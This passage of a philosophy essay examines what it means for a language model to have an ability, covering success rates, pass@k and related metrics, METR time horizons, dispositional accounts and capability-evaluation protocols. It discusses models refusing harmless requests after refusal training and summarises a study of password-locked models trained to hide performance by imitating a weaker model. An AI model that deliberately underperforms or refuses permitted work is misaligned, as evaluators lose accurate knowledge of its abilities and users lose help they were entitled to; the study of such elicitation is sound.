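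Whether Turri's first premise is true depends partly on what an achievement is. *Reliable Knowledge*, another reply to him, notes that he is the only one among those who treat knowledge as an achievement who doesn't require a reliable competence behind it. Philosophers who define achievement as requiring reliability will reject his premise. But their definition wouldn't settle whether Williams could get a hit off a major-league pitcher, and it would be strange to deny that he could.

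Meeker's replies don't settle it either. Hitting a ball from a machine and getting a hit in a game are different actions, and Williams was reliable only at the first. Amanda's case doesn't apply well to language models, because a failed draw is usually a wrong answer rather than a blank. Someone who reads 50 answers from the one-in-fifty model sees 49 false claims, none of them marked as a guess.

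### Lowering the bar for hard tasks

Jaster can easily answer Turri, because her view does not require a sufficient proportion to be more than half. The context could require nine in ten for very short putts and one in four for hits in baseball. No fixed cut-off would work for every case, since it would have to be above 50 per cent to deny that Kenny's man can pick a red card, but 40 per cent or lower to allow that Williams can get a hit.

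The cut-off for a given task should not depend on how well rivals perform. Williams stands out because other professionals do worse, but this explains our admiration for him better than it explains what he can do. A mediocre professional who gets a hit one time in five can still get a hit. Nor should an ability disappear because others improve. Suppose a model solves a problem on one draw in fifty when no other model ever does, and a year later its rivals solve it on every draw. The old model has the same ability as before.

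Difficulty is a better standard, but it has to be measured independently of the failures. Otherwise, any success rate could be excused by calling the task hard. The success rate of blind guessing gives a minimum. A success chance of 0.02 is twenty times what random guessing achieves on a question whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On a question with four options, it is far worse than guessing and suggests that something is steering the model away from the right option. Beating the guessing rate isn't enough, though, since hardly anyone would say that a model can answer a four-option question if it picks the right option 27 per cent of the time.

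Any exact cut-off is therefore somewhat arbitrary, as an exact height for "tall" would be. This is only a weak objection to a theory that treats degrees of ability as basic, because two models with success chances of 0.49 and 0.51 differ very little in ability even if the cut-off falls between them. It is a more serious problem for a report that gives only the verdict and not the rate, because the reader can't apply a different cut-off.

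### What a sampler measures, and what it leaves open

The success view has a technical problem when applied to people that largely does not arise for models. Jaster considers her ability to jump. The relevant situations are those in which her muscles are as they actually are, and they include one for every possible length of each of her hairs. There are therefore infinitely many relevant situations, and infinitely many in which she intends to jump and does, so dividing one count by the other does not give a proportion.

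Jaster suggests measuring regions of possible situations instead of counting their members. The philosopher John Bigelow proposed in 1976 that a measure of similarity between possible worlds could supply distances, and one can get sizes from distances. Jaster admits that the right measure of similarity is hard to find. If proportions fail altogether, she would use probabilities.

A sampler supplies those probabilities. Once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, every possible answer has a definite probability, so nobody has to judge how similar one draw is to another. The chance of success, p, is then an exact rate, which we can estimate as precisely as we like by drawing more samples.

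This covers one prompt, but claims about general ability usually concern many. "The model can solve quadratic equations" covers equations with small and large numbers, in plain and in wordy questions. The sampler doesn't determine which of these to include or how much weight to give each, so someone has to decide. The model's success rate depends on that choice, much as a golfer's depends on which putts we count.

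Kittle distinguishes between global and local abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a tennis player who can serve only on a good court with little wind. Her general ability to serve is local because she can use it only in a narrow range of conditions. A model that solves equations only when they appear in one standard format also has a local ability, even if it never fails in that format.

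### Two models that both score 50 per cent

An average over prompts can hide a large difference in reliability. Suppose that, on a large set of problems, one model has a 0.5 chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half of them and never solves the rest. A test that samples one answer per problem would give both models a score of about 50 per cent.

With ten draws per problem, the models look quite different. The table gives the average share of problems that each model answers correctly in at least a given number of the ten draws.

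| Correct draws required, out of ten | Even model | Divided model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 (pass@10) | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| At least 3 | 0.945 | 0.5 |
| At least 5 | 0.623 | 0.5 |
| At least 8 | 0.055 | 0.5 |
| All 10 (all-ten success) | 0.001 | 0.5 |

The even model can solve almost every problem if one correct draw in ten is enough, but almost none if all ten must be correct. The divided model gets the same score however many correct draws are required.

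On the success view, how the two models compare depends on which ability is in question. If the ability is "solving problems of this kind", and the relevant situations range over both problems and draws, the models have the same success rate and so the same degree of ability. If the ability is solving a particular problem, the divided model is fully able to solve some problems and completely unable to solve others, while the even model has the same middling ability on all of them. A person who solved half the problems would usually fall between the two, knowing some topics better than others.

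Two draws per problem are enough to tell these models apart. The divided model's two results on a problem always agree, while the even model's agree only half the time, so the chance that the even model's results would agree on all of ten problems is about one in a thousand. The choice of problems also affects only the divided model's score. If 80 per cent of the problems in a test happen to be ones it can solve, its score rises to 80 per cent, while the even model's stays at 50.

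### Tests that require repeated success

Results on real tests lie between these extremes. In *τ-bench*, a customer-service test from 2024, another language model plays the customer. On retail tasks such as changing an order, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, succeeded about 61 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts at only about 25 per cent of the tasks. An even model, with a chance of 0.61 on every task, would have succeeded on all eight attempts at 0.61^8, or about 2 per cent, of the tasks, and a divided model would have done so at 61 per cent.

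Later models fail less often but show the same pattern. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 78 per cent of the retail tasks on one attempt and 58 per cent on all five attempts. If the model had been equally likely to complete every task, the second figure would have been 29 per cent, so its failures were unevenly spread over the tasks. But the two figures don't show whether it nearly always failed some of them. It would have got about the same scores by always completing 57 per cent of the tasks and completing the rest half the time. A shop using the model would need to know which tasks it nearly always fails, if any, because it could pass those to human staff but might retry the others.

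All-k success has a drawback as a threshold, which is that it tightens as k grows. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure, G-Pass@k, that sets the required proportion separately from the number of draws. It is the probability that at least a proportion τ of k draws is correct. For one problem and independent draws,

G-Pass@k = Σⱼ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

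where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of k, and the sum runs from the smallest whole number not below τk up to k. A very small τ turns it into pass@k, and τ = 1 turns it into all-k success. The rows of the table above are values of G-Pass@10 for five different requirements. To avoid relying on one cut-off, Liu and colleagues also average the measure over values of τ between 0.5 and 1.

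As k increases, G-Pass@k approaches 1 for problems where p is above τ and 0 for problems where p is below τ. Its average over a set of problems therefore approaches Cover@τ, the share of problems the model solves on at least a proportion τ of draws. Cover@τ applies the success view to each problem, with τ as the sufficient proportion. The even model passes every problem when τ is 0.4 and none when τ is 0.6. Both results are correct, but either one alone gives a wrong idea of the model.

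### How long a task, and how often

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, expresses their ability as a length of time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and ran models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

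The choice between the two makes a great difference. In December 2025 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The curve is logistic, which means that each equal change in the logarithm of the odds of success multiplies the task length by the same factor. These two points therefore fix the rest of it:

| Required success rate | Task length on the curve |
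|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last two rows are calculated from METR's estimates, and a fitted curve is unreliable that far from its middle. They still show how much a claim like "this model can do five-hour tasks" depends on requiring success only half the time.

The 50% figures have since grown beyond what METR can measure well. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

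METR's percentages also combine variation between attempts at the same task with variation between tasks, so they can't distinguish the even model from the divided one. A 50 per cent success rate on five-hour tasks could mean that a model completes every such task on half of its attempts, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others. Retrying after a failure would help only in the first case. Telling the two cases apart would require the success rate on each task over several attempts, not just the curve.

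### When the stakes are high

If context sets the cut-off, the stakes may be part of that context. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, analyse a model's capabilities in terms of reliable success, and suggest that a lower success rate may be enough when the output is harmful. A company might say that a model can't write its invoices if only one in fifty comes out right, but a safety officer would not say that a model can't give instructions for making a poison if one answer in fifty contained working ones.

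The success view can accept both statements. Jaster holds that what counts as a success and how often it must come both depend on some purpose that matters in the context. An attacker who can ask many times and recognise a good answer needs only one good answer, while the company needs nearly every invoice to be right.

But high stakes may change what we should do about an ability without changing whether the ability is there. If two people are looking at a frozen lake and one of them has a child with her, she has reason to demand better evidence before stepping on the ice, but having more to lose doesn't make the ice weaker. On this view, the company and the safety officer should both report a success chance of 0.02, then make different decisions because success and failure have different consequences for each of them. People with different concerns could then use the same report, and we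 would avoid saying that a model gained an ability when someone thought of a dangerous use for it.

The meaning of "can" will still shift in ordinary speech, though, and a low cut-off brings back the old difficulty of counting luck as ability. For example, a program that guesses four-digit codes at random might be attached to a safe full of explosives. Each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the safe. With unlimited tries, the program is a serious danger, and a guard would be right to disconnect it. If he says that it can open the safe, he is right about the risk, but the program has no information about the code.

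## Ability as a disposition, and what can hide it

A success rate measures how often an agent succeeds, but it does not identify what in the agent produces those successes. Dispositional accounts of ability start with that underlying feature. They treat an ability as a lasting feature of the agent, like the fragility of a glass, and allow that something may prevent it from showing. An agent with a low success rate may therefore have little ability, or it may have plenty that something is keeping it from exercising.

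### Why a fragile glass may not break

A disposition is a property such as fragility, solubility or irritability. A glass is fragile the whole time it stands in the cupboard, even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers usually define a disposition by a trigger, such as being struck, and a manifestation, such as breaking. The obvious analysis then resembles the simple conditional analysis of ability:

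An object is fragile if and only if it would break if it were struck.

Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, describe four kinds of case in which an analysis of this form goes wrong.

| Case | Is the disposition there? | Is the conditional true? |
|---|---|---|
| Fink: a safety device turns a live wire off as soon as anything touches it | Yes | No |
| Reverse fink: a device turns a dead wire on as soon as anything touches it | No | Yes |
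| Mask: packing protects a fragile glass | Yes | No |
| Mimic: a blow to a sturdy concrete block sets off explosives attached to it | No | Yes |

A fink removes the disposition at the moment of the test, while a mask leaves it in place and only prevents its manifestation. In both cases the conditional "it would break if struck", or its equivalent for the wire, is false even though the object has the disposition. According to Vetter and Jaster, this happens because the conditional depends on everything around the object, whereas the disposition depends mainly on the object's own stable make-up.

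One could write the exceptions into the analysis and say that the glass would break if struck *while not packed*. Turyn objects in *On dispositional masks* that infinitely many things could protect a glass, so the list would never end. A general clause such as "in ideal conditions for breaking" is too broad, because a sheet of paper would also break in such conditions. And if the laws of nature involve chance, a fragile glass might survive a fall even if we specified every detail of the circumstances.

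### Disposed to succeed when trying

In the 2000s Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara proposed that abilities are dispositions triggered by the agent's own attempt or choice. This is narrower than saying that abilities are dispositions to act, which can't be right. Someone who could recite the alphabet during a samba, in Vetter and Jaster's example, may never feel inclined to, and many people are disposed to miss deadlines, which is hardly an ability. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, calls Smith, Vihvelin and Fara "dispositional compatibilists" because they wanted to show that a person could have acted otherwise even if determinism is true.

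Fara's version, from 2008, is the simplest:

S has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if S is disposed to do A when S tries to do it in those circumstances.

A gymnast who is drunk or standing on a rocking boat would fall over if she tried to do a handstand, so the simple conditional analysis implies that she is unable to do one. On Fara's account, she keeps the ability, because being drunk or on a rocking boat only masks it.

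Vihvelin's 2004 version is more specific about the basis of the disposition. S has the ability to do A if S has some intrinsic property that, together with S's trying, would cause S to do A, provided that S kept the property for long enough. The proviso handles finks by setting aside cases in which the attempt destroys the property. Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* examines Vihvelin's 2013 account, which requires only success in a suitable proportion of test cases. To test whether someone can ride a bicycle, for example, we consider cases in which she has a bicycle and somewhere to ride it, and no bully is waiting to push her off.

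Vihvelin's account is close to Jaster's success view, except that she removes the masked cases before counting successes. Clarke points out that this makes the account partly circular. To decide which cases to remove, we need to know what would mask the ability to ride a bicycle, for example, and that seems to require already knowing what the ability is.

Smith (2003) describes a person who fails to think of an answer she could have thought of. In his view, she could have thought of it because some lasting feature of her brain would have led her to the answers to a whole range of similar questions. When a model fails on one problem, an evaluator can check something similar by changing the numbers and wording and trying again.

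### Mechanisms that cannot start

Vetter and Jaster discuss Betty, who is in a coma and can't raise her arm. If she tried to raise it, she would no longer be in a coma, and her arm would go up. She therefore seems to have the disposition to raise her arm if she tries, but not the ability to raise it. Fara replied that nothing is disposed to respond to a trigger that it can't undergo. On this view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, because it can't be dropped. But it is hard to believe that a nail could take away the ball's bounciness.

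Vihvelin answered that an ability may be a bundle of dispositions, and that Betty lacks some of the bundle, such as the disposition to form intentions in response to her desires. Vetter and Jaster reply by changing the coma. In their version, it prevents Betty from having any mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that would take her from one mental state to the next. All her dispositions are then in order, yet in an important sense she can't add 279 and 315 in her head, because she has no mental states for the mechanisms to work on.

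Model weights that are stored on a disk and not running are in much the same position as Betty. Once someone loads them, the prompt supplies the input from outside. Whether the model could start by itself then matters only to those who think an ability must include the power to begin.

Clarke thinks it must include something of the kind. When a stone hits a vase, whether the vase breaks depends on how hard the blow is and how fragile the vase is, and it isn't up to the vase. Adding chance doesn't make it up to the vase either. If human abilities have the same structure, with an attempt in place of the stone, Clarke asks how it could ever be up to a person whether she exercises one. Vihvelin answers that people have control because of their particular dispositions, such as dispositions to deliberate and to criticise their own motives. Clarke accepts that these differences are important but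 doesn't think they answer his question.

He also gives a counterexample to Vihvelin's treatment of finks. Sam has a loose nerve in his shoulder that would disconnect if he tried to raise his right arm. The nerve is connected now, and if he tried *and it stayed connected*, his arm would go up. Vihvelin's analysis therefore appears to imply that Sam has the ability to raise his arm, although he would fail every time he tried.

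### Poets, sprinters and potentiality

Another problem is the use of trying as the trigger. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter imagines a brilliant poet who sits at her desk for days and writes nothing, until a poem comes to her while she is washing the dishes. She is an able poet, but she isn't disposed to write poems when she tries. Fara had allowed for indirect ways of trying, such as doing long division to fall asleep. Vetter objects that if any helpful step counts as trying, people will have far too many abilities on this account. She can't jump three metres high, but she would count as able to because she could get on a trampoline.

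Even when trying is the right trigger, trying may rarely succeed. Usain Bolt once ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, and Vetter and Jaster say he has the ability to do so, although he nearly always fails when he tries. They think a disposition, unlike an ability, has to show itself with reasonable reliability when nothing interferes. Vetter suggests in a footnote that, other things being equal, the trigger should make the manifestation more likely than not. By that standard, the one-in-fifty model has no disposition to solve its problem when prompted.

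Ability could be defined without setting a success rate, as a disposition to do something successfully *when one does it at all*. This works for playing the piano, which one can do well or badly. But if Bolt ran 100 metres in five seconds, he would have done it successfully, so the definition implies that he can. It also implies that every model can solve every problem, because any model that solves a problem has succeeded in solving it.

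Vetter's alternative drops the trigger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that an ability is a kind of potentiality, which relates its bearer only to a manifestation. A glass has a potentiality to break, with no need to add "when struck". In her 2015 book *Potentiality*, she argues that potentialities come in degrees. A desk can break too, but we call only the glass fragile because it has the potentiality to a much higher degree. The degree required depends on context.

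The poet and Bolt are no longer a problem, since neither needs a trigger that usually works. But potentialities obey the same logical principles as possibility, so Vetter needs another explanation of Kenny's card-drawer. Lucky guessers are also a problem. The program that answers every question with a random whole number has some potentiality to give the right answer, and a low degree of potentiality doesn't distinguish it from a model that works towards the answer but seldom finishes.

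### A tendency of 0.02

Some dispositions, such as those of dice and radioactive atoms, involve chance. Turyn takes the standard definition from a 1982 paper by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson. In an ordinary disposition, the trigger and the object's make-up are together enough to produce the manifestation, while in a chancy one they are enough to produce a certain probability of it. For example, tossing a fair coin gives it a probability of one half of landing heads.

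Philosophers call such tendencies propensities, and they disagree about what has them. Karl Popper, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, ascribed a propensity to the whole experimental arrangement. He pointed out that a loaded die would show little bias in very weak gravity, so the bias can't belong to the die alone. D. H. Mellor, in *The Matter of Chance* (1971), ascribed the propensity to the die. In his view, the die displays a spread of chances over the six faces on every throw, whichever face comes up.

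For a language model, the weights are the lasting basis, and the probability distribution over possible answers is the tendency. On Popper's view, the 0.02 chance of success belongs to the weights, the prompt and the decoding rule together. On Mellor's view, the weights have a disposition to produce this distribution when run with that prompt and decoding rule, and they display it fully on every draw, including the 49 in 50 that fail.

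A failed draw is therefore not a case of masking. Turyn shows that Fara's definition of masking is wrong on this point. Fara counts an ability as masked whenever someone tries in the right circumstances, keeps the ability, and fails. Suppose that a glass has a 90 per cent chance of breaking when dropped. If it stays whole, Fara's definition, applied to the glass, implies that something masked its fragility, even though the conditions were exactly the same as in drops where it breaks. It would be just as wrong to say that a coin's disposition to land tails was masked whenever it landed heads. The new dispositionalists treat Austin's golfer as a case of masking, and Vetter adds a gust of wind as the mask, but Austin mentions no wind. If nothing interfered with the putt, the golfer's miss is more like the coin landing heads.

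A model with a 0.02 tendency to succeed could have both a weak ability and a strong disposition to fail, since the two descriptions fit the same numbers. But "failure" covers many different results. Suppose one model gives the same wrong answer, 42, on 98 of 100 draws. It has a strong disposition to answer 42, which probably has a cause worth looking for, such as a misreading of the question. If another model gives 98 different wrong answers, it has no strong disposition to give any one of them, and its failures need no more explanation than a die's tendency not to show a six.

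Vetter's "more likely than not" also depends on the length of the trial. An atom with a 2 per cent chance of decaying in any given minute will probably not decay in the next minute but will probably decay within 35 minutes, though the atom is the same in both cases. Similarly, the one-in-fifty model is more likely than not to solve its problem at least once in 35 draws. The atom also needs no trigger, which favours potentiality over the two-part picture of trigger and manifestation. We can say that the atom has a potentiality to decay, and the model a potentiality to solve the problem, each to a degree that the probability measures.

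### Declining and erring

Companies train their chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with making weapons, and a model may then decline harmless requests that look similar. Suppose that this has happened with the mathematics problem. On 98 draws out of 100 the model politely says that it can't help, and on the other two it solves the problem. Its success chance is 0.02, the same as that of a model which always attempts the problem and gets it wrong 98 times. The success chance is a product of two factors:

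p = P(the model attempts an answer) × P(the answer is right, given an attempt)

| Model | Declines | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share of attempts that are right | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 98 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0.02 |
| Mixed | 90 | 8 | 2 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Erring | 0 | 98 | 2 | 2% | 0.02 |

Pass@k and all-k success can't distinguish these models, because both depend only on p when draws are independent. To tell the models apart, an evaluator has to read the failures, or at least count refusals separately from errors.

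On Turyn's account, refusal can count as a mask. Something masks a disposition if it is present, if the object would manifest the disposition less with it than without it (given the same underlying basis for the disposition), and if it is part of the cause of the decrease. "Less" can mean less often or to a lower degree. Bubble wrap that cuts a glass's chance of breaking from 50 to 20 per cent is a mask, and so is packing that lets the glass chip but not shatter. Refusal training that still lets through two answers in a hundred can therefore be a mask, as can training that leads a model to answer vaguely and leave out the step that matters.

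Unlike bubble wrap, refusal training works by changing the weights, so the mask is inside the object. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal. Turyn reports that Sungho Choi thinks it can't. If Randy, a football player, drops the ball on his way to the end zone, Choi would say that Randy has a chancy disposition to score and that nothing inside him masked it. Turyn agrees about Randy but thinks alcohol is different, because being drunk is an internal state that interferes with what a person can do.

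If Choi is right, the declining model has a disposition of 0.02, with no stronger disposition hidden behind it. This seems to miss a real difference between the declining model and the erring one. The drunk gymnast suggests a better test, whether we can remove the interference and leave the mechanism working. Once sober, she will do handstands again without new lessons. If a separate program withholds a model's answers, the model passes this test easily, because an operator can switch the program off. If refusal training makes the model decline, we need an experiment to find out whether it passes, because the training might also have damaged the mechanism that solved the problem.

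The share of right answers among the attempts doesn't replace that experiment. Two right answers out of two is weak evidence, because a model whose attempts were right only a quarter of the time would still get both right one time in sixteen. More draws would fix this, but they wouldn't show how well the model would answer on the draws where it declines. It may decline on most draws and attempt an answer only when it happens to have started well. If it stopped declining, the additional answers might be much worse than the two it gives now.

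### Revealing an ability and creating one

The simplest experiment is to change the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before a model's answer. With an OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on one set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on the harder GSM8K set. Irrelevant sentences in the same place did not help. The weights did not change, and the added sentence contained no information about any of the problems, so the model already had whatever produced the right answers.

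It's less clear that the original prompt had *masked* the ability, because writing out the steps may be more like using pencil and paper. Someone who can multiply four-digit numbers on paper may be unable to do it in her head. Taking the paper away doesn't mask an ability to do it in her head, because she doesn't have that ability. In that case, the experiment revealed an ability to solve the problems in writing, and the low scores accurately measured the ability to answer at once.

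Further training is harder to interpret, because it changes the weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built a test case in which they already knew the ability was present. They trained models to perform normally when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, such a model gives poor answers rather than declining, like the erring model in the table. The researchers then trained the locked models further without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden performance in full, and training on one kind of task could also unlock others.

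Wrong answers, like refusals, can thus mask an ability. The study also suggests how to recognise training that reveals an ability when nobody has a password. A handful of examples is too little to teach a difficult skill from scratch, and could hardly teach skills that the examples don't involve. An evaluator can strengthen the case by giving the same examples to a comparable model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the examples taught the skill rather than revealed it.

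Training creates an ability when it supplies what was missing. Vetter makes this point against Fara's loose notion of trying. A person who can't swim could take lessons, but this shows only that she could *become* able to swim. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model can work in this way. Almost any model might learn almost anything with enough training, so success after long training is poor evidence of what the model could do before.

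Practice falls between the two. Suppose that reinforcement learning raises the erring model's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.9 by rewarding the right answers it already gives. On Vetter's account, the model had the potentiality all along and now has it to a higher degree. On Fara's account, if a disposition must make success more likely than not, the model had no ability before the training and has one afterwards. The two accounts are easier to reconcile for the model that declines to answer. If a little training stops the refusals and the answers turn out to be right, Fara can say that the model had the ability from the start but it was masked.

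## Lucky success and success that comes from competence

Changing the prompt or adding a little training can show that a model had an ability it was failing to use. We can also overestimate a model, because a right answer may not come from the ability it seems to show. A locksmith and a program that guesses codes at random can open the same safe. Some philosophers therefore hold that ability depends on why attempts succeed as well as how often.

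### Sosa's archer

Ernest Sosa, a philosopher best known for his work on knowledge, explains the idea with an archer. Greco, in *Epistemic Explanations*, a review of Sosa's 2021 book of that name, sets out three terms:

- A shot is accurate if it hits the target.
- It is adroit, or skilful, if it manifests the archer's competence.
- It is apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit.

In 3:16 AM's *the virtue epistemologist*, Sosa says that "apt" is just a handy label for an attempt whose success manifests the agent's competence. A shot can be accurate and skilful without being apt. Suppose an archer shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bullseye. She hit the target by luck, even though she shot skilfully.

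It is harder to say which draws are apt, because every correct draw depends partly on the model and partly on which random numbers came up. When the success chance p is 0.9, a correct draw seems due mostly to the model. When p is 0.02, the seed looks more like the second gust of wind, which blows the archer's arrow back on course. Unlike the gust, though, the seed doesn't correct an error, and it leads to a working program only because the model gives the right tokens a fair probability at each step. Sosa requires that success come "sufficiently" from competence, and he would have to say how much is sufficient before his account could decide the one-in-fifty case.

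### Whether a miss can exercise an ability

If some successes don't come from an ability, perhaps some failures do. Alan Millar denies this because he holds that a person exercises an ability to do something if and only if she succeeds in doing it. Carter notes in *Exercising Abilities* that, on this view, someone who is able to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but draws with him fifty times in a row hasn't exercised that ability once.

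Carter thinks Millar is wrong, and gives the example of Paul, who has to show that he can vault over a bar at 10 feet. A rival tells him that the bar must be at 13 feet, so he sets it there and clears it. His coach would be silly to ask for another jump at 10 feet, because Paul has already exercised his ability to clear a 10-foot bar, even though the bar he cleared was at 13 feet.

Carter also objects that Millar's view gets the timing wrong. A runner hasn't run a mile until she finishes it, so on this view she apparently isn't exercising her ability to run a mile while she is running it. The view also makes practice hard to describe, since people often improve an ability by exercising it in attempts that fail.

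Millar's treatment of unreliable abilities is directly relevant to sampling. He imagines that he can throw a basketball into the basket from ten metres on about 10 per cent of his attempts. He says that he exercises this ability only in a series of throws with a success rate of roughly 10 per cent, not in a single basket or a near miss. Carter, like Turri, uses the example of Ted Williams, who averaged 344 hits per 1,000 at-bats over a career of 7,706. On Millar's view, Williams would have exercised his ability only seven times. That figure depends on counting in thousands, and a roughly matching rate could show up over a few dozen at-bats. Even so, it would be odd to deny that Williams exercised his ability whenever he got a hit.

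For Millar, neither the correct draw nor any of the 49 failures in the one-in-fifty case exercises the model's ability, although a batch of several hundred draws might. Carter prefers Sosa's view, which divides a person's competence into three parts: her inner skill, the shape she is in, and her situation. A good driver has the skill even when she is asleep, but she is in the right shape only when awake and sober, and in the right situation only on a decent road. A missed basketball shot can still be skilful if it comes from a disposition to succeed reliably enough in suitable conditions.

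Austin's golfer therefore exercised his ability when he missed the short putt. The failed draws are different because the disposition behind them rarely produces a right answer, even in suitable conditions. The model may still exercise other abilities in a failed draw. If it sets up the right equation, expands it correctly and then drops a minus sign, it has exercised an ability to do algebra.

### What Harding and Sharadin require

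Harding and Sharadin apply this kind of thinking to language models. They start with a simple test that they think nobody should accept, in which a model counts as having an ability if it answers a single question correctly and as lacking it otherwise. They explain what is wrong with the test using the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Kevin might get one vase right by guessing, so a single success does not show that he has the ability. The more reliably he succeeds over a range of vases, the stronger the evidence that he has it. Harding and Sharadin call this requirement reliability. It is why researchers give little weight to a few hand-picked examples of what a model can do, and it rules out programs like UNIFORM.

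Kevin might also know his vases but fail because he is distracted or the room is dark. An account of ability must therefore distinguish competence, the ability itself, from performance, its use on a particular occasion. Changing the prompt, the sampling procedure or even the tokenizer can greatly change a model's results, but Harding and Sharadin think the underlying ability often stays the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model that can't reply in the format required by a test of reasoning about false beliefs, but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative endings.

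Even reliable success across many vases would not establish that Kevin can tell forgeries from genuine vases. He may have seen all of these vases before and memorised their labels, or he may be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. Harding and Sharadin's remaining requirement, non-coincidence, is that an account must explain why successes like these are not evidence of the ability and provide a way to identify them.

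In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use two students to illustrate both kinds of mismatch between performance and competence. One student passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, and the other knows it but fails because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models nearly always look for the first kind of mismatch and seldom for the second.

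### Three ways to reach 57

Harding and Sharadin think that researchers usually work with a definition that ignores coincidence, on which a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. Their own definition adds a conditional:

A model is able to do A if and only if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across test questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing A, the model succeeds in doing A.

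The "if" clause does the work that "if S tries" does in the conditional analysis of human ability. Harding and Sharadin use the word "trying" for convenience, without claiming that models have wills or intentions. They also offer a behavioural test of whether an output is directed at a task. It has two parts:

1. The output changes when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to the task.
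2. The output stays the same when she changes the input in a way that doesn't matter.

In their example, a model is asked "What is 23 + 34?" and replies 57. It might have added the numbers. But the user might also have told it to answer 57 to every question, or to output a random number between 50 and 60. All three replies are correct, but only the first is evidence that the model can add.

| How the model reaches 57 | Reply if 23 becomes 24 | Reply to "the sum of 23 and 34" | Result |
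|---|---|---|---|
| It adds | 58 | 57 | Passes both parts |
| It obeys "output 57" | 57 | 57 | Fails the first part |
| It picks a random number | Probably not 57 | Probably not 57 | Probably fails the second part |

The evaluator can confirm a rival explanation in the same way. If the model is following an instruction to output 57, changing that number to 61 should change the reply to 61.

A model that answers at random can pass the test by luck. If it picks each of the 11 numbers from 50 to 60 equally often, it gives a different reply to the changed sum with probability 10/11 and repeats 57 for the reworded question with probability 1/11, so it passes both parts about 8 per cent of the time. Lucky passes would be rarer if the test included more rewordings or required the reply to the changed sum to be 58, not just different from 57.

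### The protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and write many test questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Give the model every question and record its outputs.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which outputs are directed at the task, and discard the rest.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it has the ability. If it does so under none, conclude that it lacks it.

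An invented test of addition with 100 sums shows the effect of step 4.

| Prompt | Right answers | Outputs kept as attempts | Right answers among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 57 | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| The question after worked examples | 92 | 97 | 92 (95%) |
| The question with its answer written in | 100 | 0 | None to count |

With the bare question, the model often writes about arithmetic without giving an answer, and the protocol doesn't count this against it. With the third prompt, the model gets a perfect score by copying the answer from the prompt. The evaluator finds this out by changing the problem and leaving the old answer in place, which the model then repeats. Because the protocol excludes prompts that let the model copy the answer, an evaluator can compare two models using the prompt that works best for each.

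On this account, refusal training usually makes a model try less often without changing how often it succeeds when it tries. Harding and Sharadin admit that perfect refusal training is a problem for the account, because a model that never attempted a task under any prompt would seem to have lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. The same problem arises with the man who can't bring himself to take a red sweet. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing the idea of practical availability and measuring it for a model by the probability of the texts that would carry out the action.

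Later work has adopted parts of the account. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses its definition to describe what evaluators are looking for. *Just aware enough* (2026) applies its three requirements to tests of awareness in artificial systems, where memorisation and gaming could also be mistaken for competence.

### What the test throws away

Harding and Sharadin don't say how often a model must succeed to count as succeeding "reliably". Their definition therefore doesn't settle whether the one-in-fifty model qualifies if all its draws are attempts. It does distinguish that model from the one that nearly always declines, which has no failed attempts.

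However, the declining model's two attempts are weak evidence, and Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as the protocol discards more outputs. Even if a model gets every attempt right, an evaluator needs about 60 attempts to be 95 per cent confident that the model's success rate is above 95 per cent.

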